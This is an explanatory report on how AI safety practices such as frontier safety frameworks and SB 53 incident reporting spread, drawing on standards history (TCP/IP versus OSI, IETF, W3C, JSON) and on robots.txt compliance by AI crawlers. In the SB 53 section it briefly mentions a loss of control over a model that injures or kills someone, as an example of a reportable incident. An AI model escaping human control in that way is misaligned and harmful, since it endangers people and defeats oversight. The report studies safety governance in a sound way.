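# How Technical Safety Practices Spread Among AI Developers: Imitation, Shared Tools, Formal Standards and the Lessons of the Internet

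## What does it mean for a safety practice to spread from below or from above?

A safety practice is anything an AI developer does repeatedly to find, reduce or report the risks of its models. For example, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, limit what customers can do with the models, and may have to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. A practice usually begins at one company or in one government's rules and reaches other organisations later. This spread over time is called diffusion.

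The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (September 2025), usually shortened to SB 53, covers two safety practices, one that developers had already adopted voluntarily and one that legislators introduced. The first began in 2023, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a document on how it would handle the most severe risks of its future models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with documents of the same type, though no law required them to. SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such documents as an industry best practice. The second practice is reporting accidents to the state. Under SB 53, a developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The legislators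 cited no existing habit of such reporting, and created the duty so that public authorities would hear of these incidents promptly.

The documents that Anthropic and its competitors wrote are frontier safety frameworks. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and its framework sets out how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. Frameworks usually centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. Besides thresholds and safeguards, these include outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, internal governance,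 and the risks of a model that only the company's own staff are using.

Bottom-up diffusion starts with practitioners and works through copying, shared tools or usefulness, without an order from an authority. Top-down diffusion starts with an authority, such as a government, a funder or an official standards body, that prescribes or pushes the practice. Each term ties an origin to a mechanism, but a practice can start in one way and spread in another, so neither label fully describes the frameworks or the incident reports. Large developers in California must now publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that writes its first one today may be copying Anthropic, obeying the state, or both.

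### Standards and the bodies that write them

Much of what people know about how technical practices spread comes from the history of standards. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards organisation has approved through a set procedure. A de facto standard is a specification or habit that is in common use, whether or not any organisation has approved it. These terms are more useful than the broad definition that *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) borrows, "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior", which would cover almost any shared habit.

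Cihon's AI examples of de facto standards are software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are used to build neural networks and became common across the industry without any committee's approval. A more recent case is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI supported it from March 2025 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). Anthropic did not hand it to a foundation until December 2025, and it had set up that foundation with OpenAI, Google and other companies.

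That foundation is a consortium, a standards group that its participants run without official government recognition. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* places consortia between single companies that promote their own specifications and formal bodies that have some direct or indirect authority from government, though it says the boundaries blur. Biddle and colleagues identified 251 standards in a laptop from about 2010. Consortia had developed 44% of them, formal bodies 36% and single companies 20%.

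The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the protocols the internet runs on, including TCP/IP, which prevailed over a rival suite from the formal standards bodies. Governments have no formal role in the IETF. Its participants decide by rough consensus, which means they must address objections but do not need unanimity or a vote. They also value running code, meaning a working implementation, above a specification on paper.

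The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does comparable work for the web, writing specifications for the formats and interfaces that browsers and websites share. Nottingham (2023), in *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, notes that neither the W3C nor the IETF certifies products or formally tests them for conformance. Adopting their specifications is voluntary, but once nearly everyone has adopted one, the rest have little practical choice but to follow.

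At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), delegations from national standards bodies negotiate each standard and can take years to agree on a text. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987, and a subcommittee now writes standards for AI. ISO itself has no power to make anyone follow them.

Biddle classes the IETF as a consortium because no government backs it. This may surprise readers who think of IETF documents as model official standards, and it means that some of the most successful technical standards are not formal standards in the sense above.

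### Who starts a practice, and what makes others adopt it

The origin of a practice and the reason for its adoption are separate facts, and either can change while the other stays put.

| | Others adopt it by choice | Others adopt it because someone requires it |
|---|---|---|
| **Practitioners started it** | The Model Context Protocol; frontier safety frameworks before SB 53 | Frontier safety frameworks that large developers publish to comply with SB 53 |
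| **An authority started it** | ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, where a firm adopts it to improve its own management | Incident reports under SB 53; ISO 26262 on the safety of road vehicles, where regulators demand it |

ISO/IEC 27001 is a formal but voluntary standard. Cihon reports that it had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017, and he counts it among the standards that firms adopt because it helps them do business. The standard can become compulsory without any change to its text if a large customer refuses to deal with uncertified suppliers or a legislature refers to it in a statute. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes this as a voluntary standard becoming a de facto mandatory one.

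The origins of these practices are less clear than the table suggests. Biddle observes that technologies have often already won their market through a consortium before they are formally standardised, so ISO sometimes only approves a standard that it appears to have started. Legislators also borrow from practitioners. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Developers can meet some of its disclosure duties with a system card or model card, the document about a new model that companies were already routinely publishing. Authorities also copy each other. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

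### What makes an organisation adopt a practice

The best-known answer comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell name three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to imitate their peers. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of what is proper, especially within professions. The scheme describes much of what happens among AI developers, but it was not meant to cover everything. Most obviously, it leaves out practices that spread because they are useful.

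A practice that benefits each firm that adopts it needs no outside pressure to spread. Some practices become more useful as more firms adopt them, which economists call a network effect. Cihon's example is the telephone, which is more useful to its owner when it can reach many others. Firms in that position want a common standard and have no reason to leave it once they have one. Cihon contrasts this with pollution. Every firm might prefer that all of them cut emissions, but each does better by not cutting its own, whatever the rest do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a standard for such a problem spreads only if somebody outside rewards compliance or punishes noncompliance. Many AI safety practices look more like pollution control than like telephones, since the developer bears the cost and much of the benefit goes to others. Cihon argued in 2019 that a safety standard for basic AI research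 was unlikely to emerge without a concerted effort by the AI community, because such research is so remote from market transactions.

Managers who cannot tell what works tend to imitate other organisations. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews several decades of studies on whom organisations imitate, and finds that they usually choose peers that resemble them or that are prestigious and successful. Two researchers who followed an elite bank's benchmarking found that it copied highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. Controversial practices spread differently. A wave of adoption may start when a former staunch opponent adopts the practice, because others take this as a sign that the dispute is largely settled.

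That bank copied its executives' former employers. People also carry professional norms with them when they change jobs, and engineers with the same training tend to agree on what a competent colleague would do. AI policy is a small field, and people move between its organisations. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out in November 2026, one of its writers had gone to the Californian office that receives the incident reports, another had gone to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. Moves like these give practices a way to spread, but they do not show that any particular practice did. Professions can also hold a practice back. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that mutual fund firms with a strong collective of financial analysts were much slower than others to offer index funds, which ran against the analysts' convictions.

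Default settings in shared tools fit DiMaggio and Powell's scheme badly. Suppose the maintainers of a widely used library switch on a safety check by default. Thousands of teams then run the check, most of them only because they installed the library rather than because they obeyed anyone, copied a rival or thought about what is proper. Nottingham, following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, similarly describes the IETF's influence as regulation by architecture, in which engineers shape conduct by deciding in advance what the technology allows and need not punish anyone afterwards. The maintainers' decision affects only teams that use their software, and a team that switches the check off may leave no public trace.

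Pressure from customers counts as coercive, even though no official is involved. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a buyer who accepts only suppliers with ISO certification. An insurer that made cover conditional on a safety practice would exert the same kind of pressure. Firms will pay to satisfy outsiders. Certification under ISO's environmental standard can cost more than $100,000 per facility, according to Cihon, and in 2017 there were over 360,000 such certifications, which firms sought partly for their standing with environmental regulators.

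Law is the plainest form of coercion, but companies also help shape it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study in which American employers changed their structures and then their practices in response to equal-employment laws, and had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Companies sometimes ask for laws themselves. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called on California in August 2026 to expand the safeguards in SB 53. A company that already pays for a safety practice has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals pay for it too, although it is a guess whether that was OpenAI's reason.

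Several of these causes are likely to operate in any real case, and they are hard to tell apart. According to an influential early study, the first organisations to adopt a practice do so for efficiency, and later ones do so for legitimacy, meaning they want to look as a proper organisation should. Decades later, other researchers found both motives among early and late adopters. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that scholars have done little work on how the three pressures interact.

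### How deep adoption goes

A company can be said to have adopted a practice in at least three senses. It may have announced the practice, for example by publishing a framework with capability thresholds. It may have implemented it, so that staff run the tests before each release. Or it may use the practice in decisions, so that a bad test result delays a launch.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organisations often announce a practice without carrying it out. Outsiders judge an organisation by its formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, and an organisation with the expected ones gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they do any good. Following the policies strictly may also interfere with the work. Organisations therefore let what they do differ from what their policies say, which sociologists call decoupling. Decoupling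 lasts as long as outsiders trust the formal structure and do not inspect the work too closely. Swedish Rail once carried out a radical reform on paper, and its managers expected near chaos but found that the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed.

In the studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson collect, decoupling is more common when the pressure to adopt is strongly coercive, when the organisation distrusts whoever applies the pressure, and when its people are not fully convinced that the practice works. For example, firms that adopted long-term pay plans for chief executives late, in response to outside pressure, were less likely than early adopters to put the plans into effect. Firms decouple less when someone with power over them is watching or when committed people inside care about the result. Compulsion can therefore produce wide but shallow adoption, and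 a count of published frameworks, whether or not they were required, measures only how many have been announced. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it, and by prohibiting materially false statements about having done so.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes another gap, between a practice and its purpose. An organisation may follow its policy fully and still not achieve what the policy was for. This is especially likely in fields where results are hard to measure or to trace to their causes. A developer could run every test in its framework, hold back a model because of the results, and still miss the real danger because the tests measured the wrong thing.

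## How did the internet's core protocols win adoption?

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that travel separately and that the receiving computer reassembles. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and routes them, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure the whole message arrives in order. Engineers call the pair TCP/IP. In the 1980s most governments expected another family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to become the world's standard, and the United States ordered its agencies to buy it. By the mid-1990s OSI had failed and TCP/IP had become the standard instead.

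The US Defense Department paid for TCP/IP and made its contractors switch to it. Then, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, practitioners with working software beat committees with official backing. People often describe the protocols' adoption as a win for bottom-up over top-down diffusion, which is fair for the later period but leaves out the Defense Department's earlier role.

### How the IETF makes a standard

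The IETF started in January 1986, more than four years after the TCP and IP specifications came out, so its procedures did not produce the two protocols. Those procedures matter because people who admire bottom-up standards usually have the IETF in mind.

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official status that expires if nobody changes it for six months. To advance, a draft normally needs a working group to adopt it. Working groups have no fixed membership, and anyone may join the mailing list, where the group reviews the draft and is supposed to make its final decisions. According to *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022), working groups adopt about 20% of drafts, and about 75% of those become Requests for Comments (RFCs), or roughly one draft in seven overall. The IETF publishes all its standards in the RFC series, whose name the network's early researchers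 chose because it sounded informal.

When the group has finished, it recommends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of directors in charge of the IETF's technical areas. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace rules from 1996, describes the next steps. The IESG announces a Last Call of at least two weeks, in which anybody may comment, and then decides whether to approve the document. If it does, the specification is published as an RFC with the rank of Proposed Standard. After at least six months it can rise to Internet Standard, but only if two or more independent implementations work with each other and are already in wide and successful use. Anyone who thinks a working group has made a technical mistake or ignored their view can take the matter to the group's chair, then to the area director, the IESG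 and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

The IETF puts less weight on running code at the start of its standards process than its reputation suggests. Bucknall and colleagues write that the IETF required working implementations to accompany proposals. But under the rules that Salz and Bradner describe, a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, although having one is a strong argument for approval. Dave Crocker, an engineer who sat on the IESG in the early 1990s, recalls in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) that IETF participants tend to build prototypes while they write a specification, and that the IETF has sometimes required them to.

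Rough consensus requires a group to address every objection, but not to satisfy every objector. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, gives the fullest explanation. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with option A will hear a lot of complaints, many of them about taste. Resnick advises the chair to ask instead whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. The group then has to deal with each objection. It may change the design, or it may decide that the fault is real but not worth fixing. In one of Resnick's examples, an objector says that protocol Y is more elegant than protocol X. Others agree, but reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X and that an untested design might not work with existing systems. The chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the objector is still unhappy, because the group has considered and answered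 the point.

An unanswered objection prevents consensus, however few people hold it. If 100 participants approve a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone addresses the warning. Resnick also describes the opposite case, in which a handful of experts have answered one member's argument for a new algorithm, and the member gets 100 people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to send emails in support. If the chair asks each of them for new information and hears nothing back, five people for and 100 against can still be rough consensus. The rule protects a minority that has found a real fault and stops a company from winning by sending more people.

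At a face-to-face IETF meeting, the chair may start a discussion by asking people to hum for one option and then for the other. If A gets the louder hum, the chair can invite A's opponents to explain what is wrong with it, and one good objection may be enough to reject it. A show of hands would give the chair the same information, but it would also suggest that the majority decides. The IETF could hardly hold a proper vote anyway, because nobody could work out who was entitled to vote.

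All this depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick concedes that many chairs have little experience, and that more and more of the IETF's actions are hard to distinguish from voting. An earlier IETF guide had described rough consensus as the dominant view of the group, so his account is partly an attempt at reform, though it changed no rules.

The IETF's motto comes from David Clark, a senior research scientist at MIT, who told its July 1992 meeting, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The historian Andrew Russell describes the talk in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, a chapter of his book on open standards (Russell, 2014). Clark spoke at the end of the fourth day of a contentious five-day meeting and gave the talk the alternative title "Apocalypse Now". On one slide, he called OSI the standards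 elephant of yesterday and placed today's elephant "right here". The talk was more a warning than a celebration, because Clark was worried about the strain of commercial growth and, even more, about the internet's poor security.

The internet was outgrowing IP's system of addresses, and some of its leaders had proposed an OSI protocol as part of the solution. According to Russell's *OSI* in IEEE Spectrum (2013), hundreds of engineers protested loudly and then removed the leaders responsible, out of prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker, who was on the IESG at the time, called this a gross mischaracterisation in a mailing-list reply, also headed *OSI* (Crocker, 2013). He said the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of selection, and people were angry because the IAB had picked it before the community could finish comparing the candidates. If Crocker is right, the engineers objected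 mainly to having the decision imposed on them, rather than to OSI itself.

### The contest with OSI

OSI grew out of an earlier failed attempt at a standard. In 1972 researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed a group to agree on a way of linking packet networks internationally. They came to favour datagrams, packets that each travel independently without a prior connection between sender and receiver. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which set up a connection first, as a telephone call does. In 1975 the group put its proposal to the CCITT, the telephone industry's international standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where they developed TCP/IP with a small community of ARPA contractors.

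Many of the others turned to ISO. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry, with French and American support, proposed a new ISO committee on packet networks. They wanted computers from different makers to work together, which would also open IBM and the telephone monopolies to competition. Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in early 1978. The chairman, Charles Bachman, divided the problem into seven layers, from physical cables up to applications such as email, so that separate committees could write the standards for each.

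ISO's rules let any interested party take part, including the companies that OSI threatened. Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum that IBM's representatives kept the work in line with IBM's business interests. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives played the squabbling delegates "like a violin". Even delegates from the same country often wanted different things. The deepest split was the old one between datagrams and virtual circuits. The two camps never resolved it and agreed to include both as options, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

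Resnick calls this kind of bargain horse-trading. Each side drops its objection to the other's proposal, and the group ends up with two unsolved problems instead of one. Crocker describes the same difference between the two camps, saying that OSI's designers included everything on anyone's wish list, while the internet's designers included only what was on everyone's.

Work on the OSI standards was also slow. Each standard had to pass through four stages, hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and people complained about details such as whether a text should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". Crocker recalls that OSI groups needed unanimity and worked only at occasional long in-person meetings. Internet engineers did most of their arguing by email and could make progress every week.

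Official support for OSI still kept growing. Its layered model became an international standard in 1984, and by then the European Economic Community, governments on three continents and large computer companies, including IBM, had committed to it. General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using incompatible equipment, was a leading supporter. The US government had paid for TCP/IP, but it also came to back OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move gradually to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered that all computers federal agencies bought after August 1990 use OSI.

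These decisions were more reasonable than they look now. The managers of the internet's government-funded backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992, so a business that wanted to connect different makes of computer had little choice but to wait for OSI.

By the time the American order took effect, OSI's own supporters were losing faith in it. In 1989 one supporter, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Two years later Louis Pouzin, the French engineer who had designed the datagram approach, wrote that governments and companies never failed to recommend OSI, but that it was easier and quicker to connect different systems with TCP products. Bucknall and colleagues add that many of the ISO committees writing OSI standards were by then coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought a rush of new users to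 the internet, and the mandates for OSI faded in the United States and Europe. A few parts of OSI survived, including X.509, the standard for the digital certificates on which internet security still depends.

### What the US government did for TCP/IP

TCP/IP had the backing of an authority, ARPA, from the start. ARPA paid for the design, and in the early 1980s it and the Defense Communications Agency also paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix that the University of California, Berkeley, was developing. Anyone who installed one of these systems got TCP/IP with it. ARPA then ordered the switch to TCP/IP on its research network, the ARPANET. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol there, and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected.

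The US government continued to support the spread of TCP/IP through the National Science Foundation, which funded two more networks that used it, CSNET for computer scientists and later NSFNET. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every other government actively opposed the internet, regarding it as a non-standard American technology, and favoured OSI. The spread of TCP/IP abroad is therefore better evidence for bottom-up diffusion than its spread in the United States, because foreign users mostly adopted it against official policy.

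Price helped the internet's protocols win adoption. Equipment makers had to buy the rival OSI specifications from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, whereas anyone could read and implement the internet's specifications for free. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a company's head of computing could choose between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive. Nobody required companies to choose the free option, but, as Russell points out, decades of government subsidy had created its commercial advantage.

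TCP/IP also benefited from a network effect. In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, Chiappa (2013), an engineer who had watched these events, called the history pretty accurate but thought it dwelt too much on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start in deployment, which made it more attractive to newcomers. Part of that head start came from the 1983 order, which moved a whole research community onto TCP/IP at once, but the growth that followed needed no further orders.

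### Which side was more open?

Russell's chapter, which has "advantages of autocratic design" in its title, reverses the usual account. He argues that the designers of TCP/IP worked in an environment they could control, while OSI's commitment to openness was its fatal flaw. Andrew Sullivan, who summarised the argument in the exchange that prompted Crocker's comments, said that the internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the Defense Department, while OSI's had to satisfy many with competing interests.

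Crocker thinks Russell got a critical point wrong, because central funding does not necessarily mean central decision-making. The funders sometimes intervened at important moments, he says, but day to day the designers had to get a collection of very independent people to agree. From about 1987 anyone could take part. The documents were free at every stage, so far more people reviewed them. On his travels Crocker kept meeting engineers who had read the RFCs, once in northern Borneo.

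The two accounts can be reconciled. Russell's fits the 1970s and the 1983 switch, when a small community designed the protocols and a single agency could impose them. Much of the openness Crocker describes came later, or concerned who could read and use the results. ISO let rival interests help write its standards but charged for the documents, while ARPA kept the group of designers small and gave the results away. Judging by the outcome, free access to the specifications and software did more for adoption than broad participation in writing them.

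Today's IETF is open to anyone, but participation is uneven. Khare and colleagues analysed more than two million emails from its public lists between 2000 and 2019. They ranked participants by how often each lay on the shortest path between two others in the network of replies. The top 10% sent about 44% of the emails and wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts each year from 2010 to 2019. Working groups were more likely to adopt drafts with influential authors, though this may partly reflect experience. Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, 342 belonged to ten organisations, and about 250 worked for the network equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

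The concentration has eased over time. In the early 2000s, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the main network of correspondents to less than half its size. By 2015–2019, it would have taken the removal of about 15%. Some concentration is to be expected wherever a few people do most of the work, but it still affects the results. Nottingham (2024), in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?*, observes that three router vendors who collaborate well will probably produce something that works well for router vendors. People who arrive later with a different interest then have to argue against an established consensus. Companies can pay staff to take part full-time, and critics cited by Bucknall and colleagues say a confrontational working style keeps non-profit organisations out.

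### Why one mandate worked and the other failed

The United States tried to impose a protocol twice within six years, with opposite results.

| | ARPA's order of 1983 | The Commerce Department's order of 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who had to obey** | ARPA's contractors on one research network | All federal agencies |
| **What they had to do** | Use TCP/IP or lose their connection | Buy computers that used OSI |
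| **State of the software** | Publicly funded versions for popular operating systems | Hard to build so that different makers' products worked together |
| **Result** | TCP/IP became the network's only protocol | The mandate faded in the 1990s |

The simplest explanation is that a mandate helped only where working code already existed. ARPA had paid for the software before it ordered the switch, so its contractors had something to switch to. The Commerce Department was relying on the market to supply products for a specification that was still growing and was so complex that compatible products were difficult to build.

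Two cases cannot prove a rule, though, and these two differed in other ways. ARPA ran the network and could cut people off, whereas the Commerce Department's order covered only purchases. An agency could buy a machine that supported OSI and go on using TCP/IP, so compliance could easily be decoupled from use. The contractors of 1983 were also a small group that depended on ARPA, and they were replacing an older protocol from the same sponsor. By 1990 OSI had to displace a network that was already growing fast, so its backers would have had a hard task even with better software.

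The slow spread of IP version 6, the successor to the original IP, suggests that the power to switch off the old protocol also mattered. The internet community defined version 6 in 1996, but it carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. Bucknall and colleagues put its share of users at around half in October 2026. Working software for it has existed for most of that time, but nobody runs the whole internet as ARPA ran the ARPANET, so nobody could set a date for everyone to switch.

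## How did web standards and informal formats spread?

The web has no central operator either, so browser makers and site owners adopt a format when they expect to gain from it. A browser that displays new pages correctly keeps its users, and a program that reads a common data format can exchange data with more programs. With some web specifications, though, the company that complies bears the burden and others gain, as with cutting pollution. Complying can mean not copying a site's pages or not recording what a person reads.

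### How the W3C approves a specification

The W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. In the process the W3C (2023) describes, people first take an interest in a topic, and staff and members then draft a charter for a working group. The group starts work once the membership supports the charter, and publishes a series of Working Drafts for comment. When it thinks the text is complete, it issues a Candidate Recommendation, and companies try the specification out in real software. Representatives of the member organisations then review the result, and if they support it, the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation. The W3C (2025) removed a further stage before publication in August 2025 to save administrative work, without lowering the requirements.

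The most demanding requirement is for working software. Under the plan for W3C's *HTML5.3*, a version of the format used to write web pages, the working group had to show that the text was clear enough to produce "independent interoperable implementations of each feature". A team that writes both the specification and the software can fill gaps in the text from memory, but a second team has only the text and will guess differently wherever it is vague. A second implementation also shows that more than one company wants the feature enough to build it. The IETF usually asks for this evidence only at its highest rank, so the W3C is stricter about what it will call a standard.

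### The browser makers and XHTML 2

The W3C learned the value of implementers' support partly from a failure. By the late 1990s many web pages contained mistakes, such as missing end tags, and each browser had its own way of interpreting them. The W3C decided to rebuild HTML on XML, a stricter format in which a program must stop at the first error. XHTML 2, first published as a draft in 2002, also gave up compatibility with existing pages. Browser makers that adopted it would still have needed all their old code for pages already on the web, and authors who rewrote their pages would have gained little that readers could see.

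At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and most participants voted against the proposal. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). They specified in detail how browsers should read HTML, including pages with mistakes, so that every browser would recover from an error in the same way. Then they added features that did not affect old pages.

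Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and the W3C's director, conceded in 2006 that the attempt to move everyone to XML at once had not worked. The W3C started a new HTML group in 2007, which took the WHATWG's text as its starting point. The W3C let the XHTML 2 group's charter lapse at the end of 2009, and HTML5 became a Recommendation in 2014. For several years the two organisations published competing versions, until the W3C agreed in 2019 to leave the writing to the WHATWG and endorse its text.

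Web standards spread from the bottom up, but from a small group of practitioners. Browser makers could overrule the W3C because a feature that no browser supports is useless to everyone else. Four of them, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, now form the WHATWG's steering group. Authors and readers can comment, but they can't block a feature the way browser makers can.

### JSON

JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, spread with even less help from standards bodies. Douglas Crockford, an American programmer, and his colleagues started using it in 2001, and he published a one-page description the following year. He took the notation from JavaScript, the programming language built into browsers, so every browser could already read it. XML was already a W3C Recommendation and had the support of the largest software companies, but programmers found JSON shorter and easier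 to handle.

A developer could also use JSON in a single application and benefit immediately, even if nobody else had heard of it. Engineers call this property incremental deployability. XHTML 2 lacked it, because web developers had no reason to write pages in it until browsers could display them, and browser makers had no reason to support it until such pages existed.

Yahoo and other web companies were offering data in JSON by 2006, when the IETF published a description of it for information only. Ecma International, a standards consortium, approved a JSON standard in 2013. In 2017, the IETF made the format a full Internet Standard, and ISO approved it as well. These documents gave people something stable to cite, but they came too late to settle every detail. For example, programs already handled records with repeated labels in different ways. The IETF could only warn that the results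 are unpredictable, because any firm rule would have broken software that people were using. The Model Context Protocol, which carries its messages in JSON, has so far followed the same order, with people using it before a standards group became involved.

### How tests made browsers agree

Even when a specification is written carefully, browsers behave differently until someone runs conformance tests, which check whether an implementation does what the specification requires. In 2005 a group of web developers published Acid2, a test page that a correct browser would draw as a smiling face. Anyone could open it and see their own browser fail. Safari passed within the year, while Internet Explorer, which most people used, took until 2009. The test covered only a few features, so a browser could pass it and still implement many others incorrectly.

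Browser makers now share a much larger collection called Web Platform Tests. Their engineers contribute tests and run them while developing their browsers, and a public website shows which tests each browser fails. The WHATWG normally accepts a change to its standards only if at least two browser makers support it and it has tests. Since 2022 the makers have also agreed each year on a list of features to make work the same way across browsers, and they publish each browser's scores.

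Nobody certifies the results or punishes a low score. The system works because a browser maker loses users when pages break, and its engineers can use the tests to find what to fix. A test suite would work just as well at finding failures in a practice that helped only people outside the company, but the company would have less reason to fix them.

### Privacy signals that companies could ignore

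Three well-known web signals ask for restraint, or for honesty that may be costly.

| | robots.txt | P3P | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it asks** | Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should avoid the pages a site lists | Websites should describe their use of personal data in a form browsers can read | Companies should not follow a user from site to site |
| **Who bears the cost** | Crawler operators | Websites that collect data | Advertisers and the sites they pay |
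| **Who gains** | Site owners | Visitors | Users |
| **Who can see a breach** | The site owner, if the crawler gives its real name | Almost nobody outside the company | Almost nobody outside the company |

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) became a W3C Recommendation in 2002, but Microsoft had already given websites a strong reason to use it. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked many cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, unless they came with a short P3P code describing an acceptable privacy policy. Websites therefore needed a code that the browser would accept, but the code did not have to be accurate.

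*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the P3P codes of 11,176 of the 33,139 websites it examined. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people had recommended online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Google's code was a sentence explaining that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted it because browsers were supposed to ignore codes they did not recognise. This is a clear case of decoupling, because Microsoft's software checked that a declaration existed but could not check what the company did with the data. The W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

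Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added one digit to each request to show that the user did not want to be tracked. Mozilla built it into Firefox in 2011, and the other large browsers soon followed. This was easy for browser makers because they only had to send the signal, while advertisers had to act on it. Nottingham attributes its failure to voluntary adoption and to disagreement at the W3C over what the term meant. Many advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data, while privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. After Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. Their main American alliance left the talks in 2013, and the working group closed in 2019 without a Recommendation.

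A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but California treats it as a legally binding request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including a claim that it had ignored the signal. The settlement gave companies a reason to comply that they never had with Do Not Track, though one case does not show how many do.

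### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Robots.txt, which has lasted longest of the three signals, is a plain text file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Martijn Koster, a software developer, proposed it in 1994, and people who ran crawlers agreed to it on a mailing list. The IETF standardised it as RFC 9309 in 2022. The file has no means of enforcement, but for most of its history search companies had good reasons to respect it. They lost little by skipping a few pages, and they depended on site owners, who wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

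AI weakened that bargain. AI companies copy pages to train models and to answer questions, and readers who have an answer seldom visit its source. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google users followed a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Site owners responded by restricting AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of restricted text from the most actively maintained sites in common training collections rose from almost none to more than a quarter, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

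Whether crawlers obey robots.txt depends heavily on the crawler. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, put three increasingly strict files on a busy university website, each for two weeks. The first asked for 30 seconds between requests, the second allowed most crawlers into only one section, and the third barred most of them from the whole site. Average compliance fell from 62% to 31% to 26%. The 62% overstates the first file's effect, because many crawlers already waited that long between requests.

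Under the complete ban, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers fetched only robots.txt. Crawlers from ByteDance, which had made no promise to obey robots.txt, and Apple, which had promised to, mostly ignored the ban. Under the partial restriction, about 70% of requests from OpenAI's crawler went outside the permitted section. These results identify crawlers by the names they gave, and other scrapers sometimes use a well-known crawler's name.

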